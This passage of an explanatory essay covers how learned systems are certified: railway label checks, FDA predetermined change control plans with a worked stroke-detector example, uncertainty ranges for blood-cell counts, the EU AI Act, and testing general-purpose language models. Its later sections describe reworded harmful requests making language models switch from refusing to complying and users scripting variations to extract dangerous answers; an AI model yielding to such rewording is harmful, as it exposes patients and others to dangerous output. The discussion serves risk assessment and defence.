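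For inaccurate labels, for example, a team might require that a second group of labellers check a random sample of track images and find that the first group missed no more than a set share of the people in them. This exposes doubts about the argument early, much as a list of defeaters does. It doesn't turn those doubts into a failure rate, so a railway would still need a separate calculation to compare the detector with the EU targets. The project was also research, and demonstrating a method is easier than convincing an authority to let passengers on board.

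### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general error limit for learned medical software. The acceptable rate of missed findings depends on the disease, on what happens after a miss, and on whether a doctor also looks at the image. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This resembles the railway principle that a new system must be at least as good as an existing one.

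Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA can authorise future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model with images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results it must achieve.
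3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If a new version follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new review if the change is significant.

Suppose a plan for software that detects strokes requires the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity, the share of strokes it finds, to exceed 90%. A new version finds 285 of the 300 strokes in the test data, or 95%, and the lower bound is about 92%, so it passes. On the new scanner alone, it finds 57 of 60 strokes, also 95%, but with fewer cases the lower bound is only 87.6%. The manufacturer may release this version for the new scanner only if the plan applies the limit to the total rather than to each scanner. The FDA should settle which applies when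 it reviews the plan, before test results show which choice favors the manufacturer.

This arrangement partly solves the problem that each update makes earlier evidence out of date, because the plan fixes the test and its pass mark in advance. The plan should also require fresh test data or limit the number of attempts.

After release, manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These reports will miss many errors of a diagnostic model, since a doctor may never learn that the model missed something. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers who use performance monitoring to control risk explain in their plan how they will detect a change in performance, investigate the cause, correct the model and inform users. The FDA also recommends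 reporting test results with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients.

The blood-cell study by Jöckel and colleagues, described earlier, gives a small example of how a system could report uncertainty to its user, in this case as a range for the number of lymphocytes. Such counts help to characterise cell therapies. The lower limit is the sum, over all cells classified as lymphocytes, of 1 minus the wrapper's uncertainty. The upper limit is the number of cells classified as lymphocytes plus the sum of the uncertainties for all other cells.

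Suppose the network classifies 20,000 of 60,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 0.5% for each of these cells and 0.2% for each of the other 40,000. The limits on the lymphocyte count are then 19,900 and 20,080, or 33.2% to 33.5% of the sample. The true count can fall outside this narrow range if the network misreads a whole cluster of similar cells at once.

In the test, the range usually contained the share found by manual sorting, but it was sometimes too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this is because cells from the same donor are not independent. The warnings were still useful, because wide ranges led them to three samples with different problems, which a doctor could not have told apart using only an error rate. In one, the network was right and the manual sorting was wrong. In another, the markers could not separate two kinds of cell, so the laboratory would need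 a new blood sample or other markers. In the third, the network had made a mistake that manual sorting could correct, although the wrapper had underestimated its extent.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act applies to many sectors and places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take account of data collected after release. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand to suit its purpose.

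Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for instance through backup systems, and resist attempts to manipulate it through its inputs or training data.

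Neither article sets a numerical error limit. As Levy and Perl point out, the Act does not quantify acceptable risk or specify how to verify that a system achieves it. The lack of a figure is defensible, because one limit for everything from recruitment software to medical devices would make little sense. However, a provider could define a lenient threshold and then pass its own test, so an authority should ask how the threshold relates to harm and when the provider chose it.

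The two articles do not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. The Act leaves the details for cars, aircraft and trains to each sector's laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules under those laws. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment. The duties for AI in such products were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

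### When the component is a general-purpose model

A stroke detector receives brain scans and returns one of a few answers. A general-purpose language model that answers doctors' questions about medicines can receive any text and produce any text. Engineers therefore can't list the situations it will face as they would list weather and lighting conditions, and a model that is accurate on common questions may do badly on the mix of questions that one hospital department asks.

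Test results also vary with wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, which kept its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A test with one version of each question can therefore give a misleading result. Engineers should try several wordings of each question but should not count them as independent trials.

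Some users will also try to provoke errors, so an average error rate is a poor guide to risk. Suppose engineers test 30,000 randomly chosen requests and find no dangerous answer. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is one in 10,000. If the true rate is at that bound, a user whose script sends 10,000 random variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. If the user then repeats or publishes the successful request, the error is no longer rare.

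Levy and Perl exclude such attacks from their certificate, because their method treats failures as random events. For deliberate misuse, a more suitable estimate would be:

rate of harm = rate of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × probability of harm after success

The first two factors depend on how determined people are and what they have learned from each other, so both can rise after release even if the model stays the same. Specialists who try to break the system can find weaknesses, but finding none does not give a statistical bound.

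The hospital's supplier may also have no control over when the model changes. A manufacturer with a change control plan decides when to retrain its own model, but a company that builds a product on another firm's language model may get a new version every few weeks. Repeating the test with 30,000 requests for each version, at one minute to check each answer, would take 500 hours of expert work. The company should at least insist on a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The AI Act helps by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations.

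The most practical way to limit the risk is to restrict the effects that the model's output can have. If the assistant suggests a dose, for example, a conventional program can compare it with the maximum for that medicine and block anything higher. Engineers can verify this check by ordinary methods, and it works for any wording, user or model version, provided the program correctly identifies the medicine and the dose. The check cannot detect a dose that is within the permitted range but wrong for a patient with kidney disease. The company still needs to test for those errors on realistic cases and repeat the tests for every new version.
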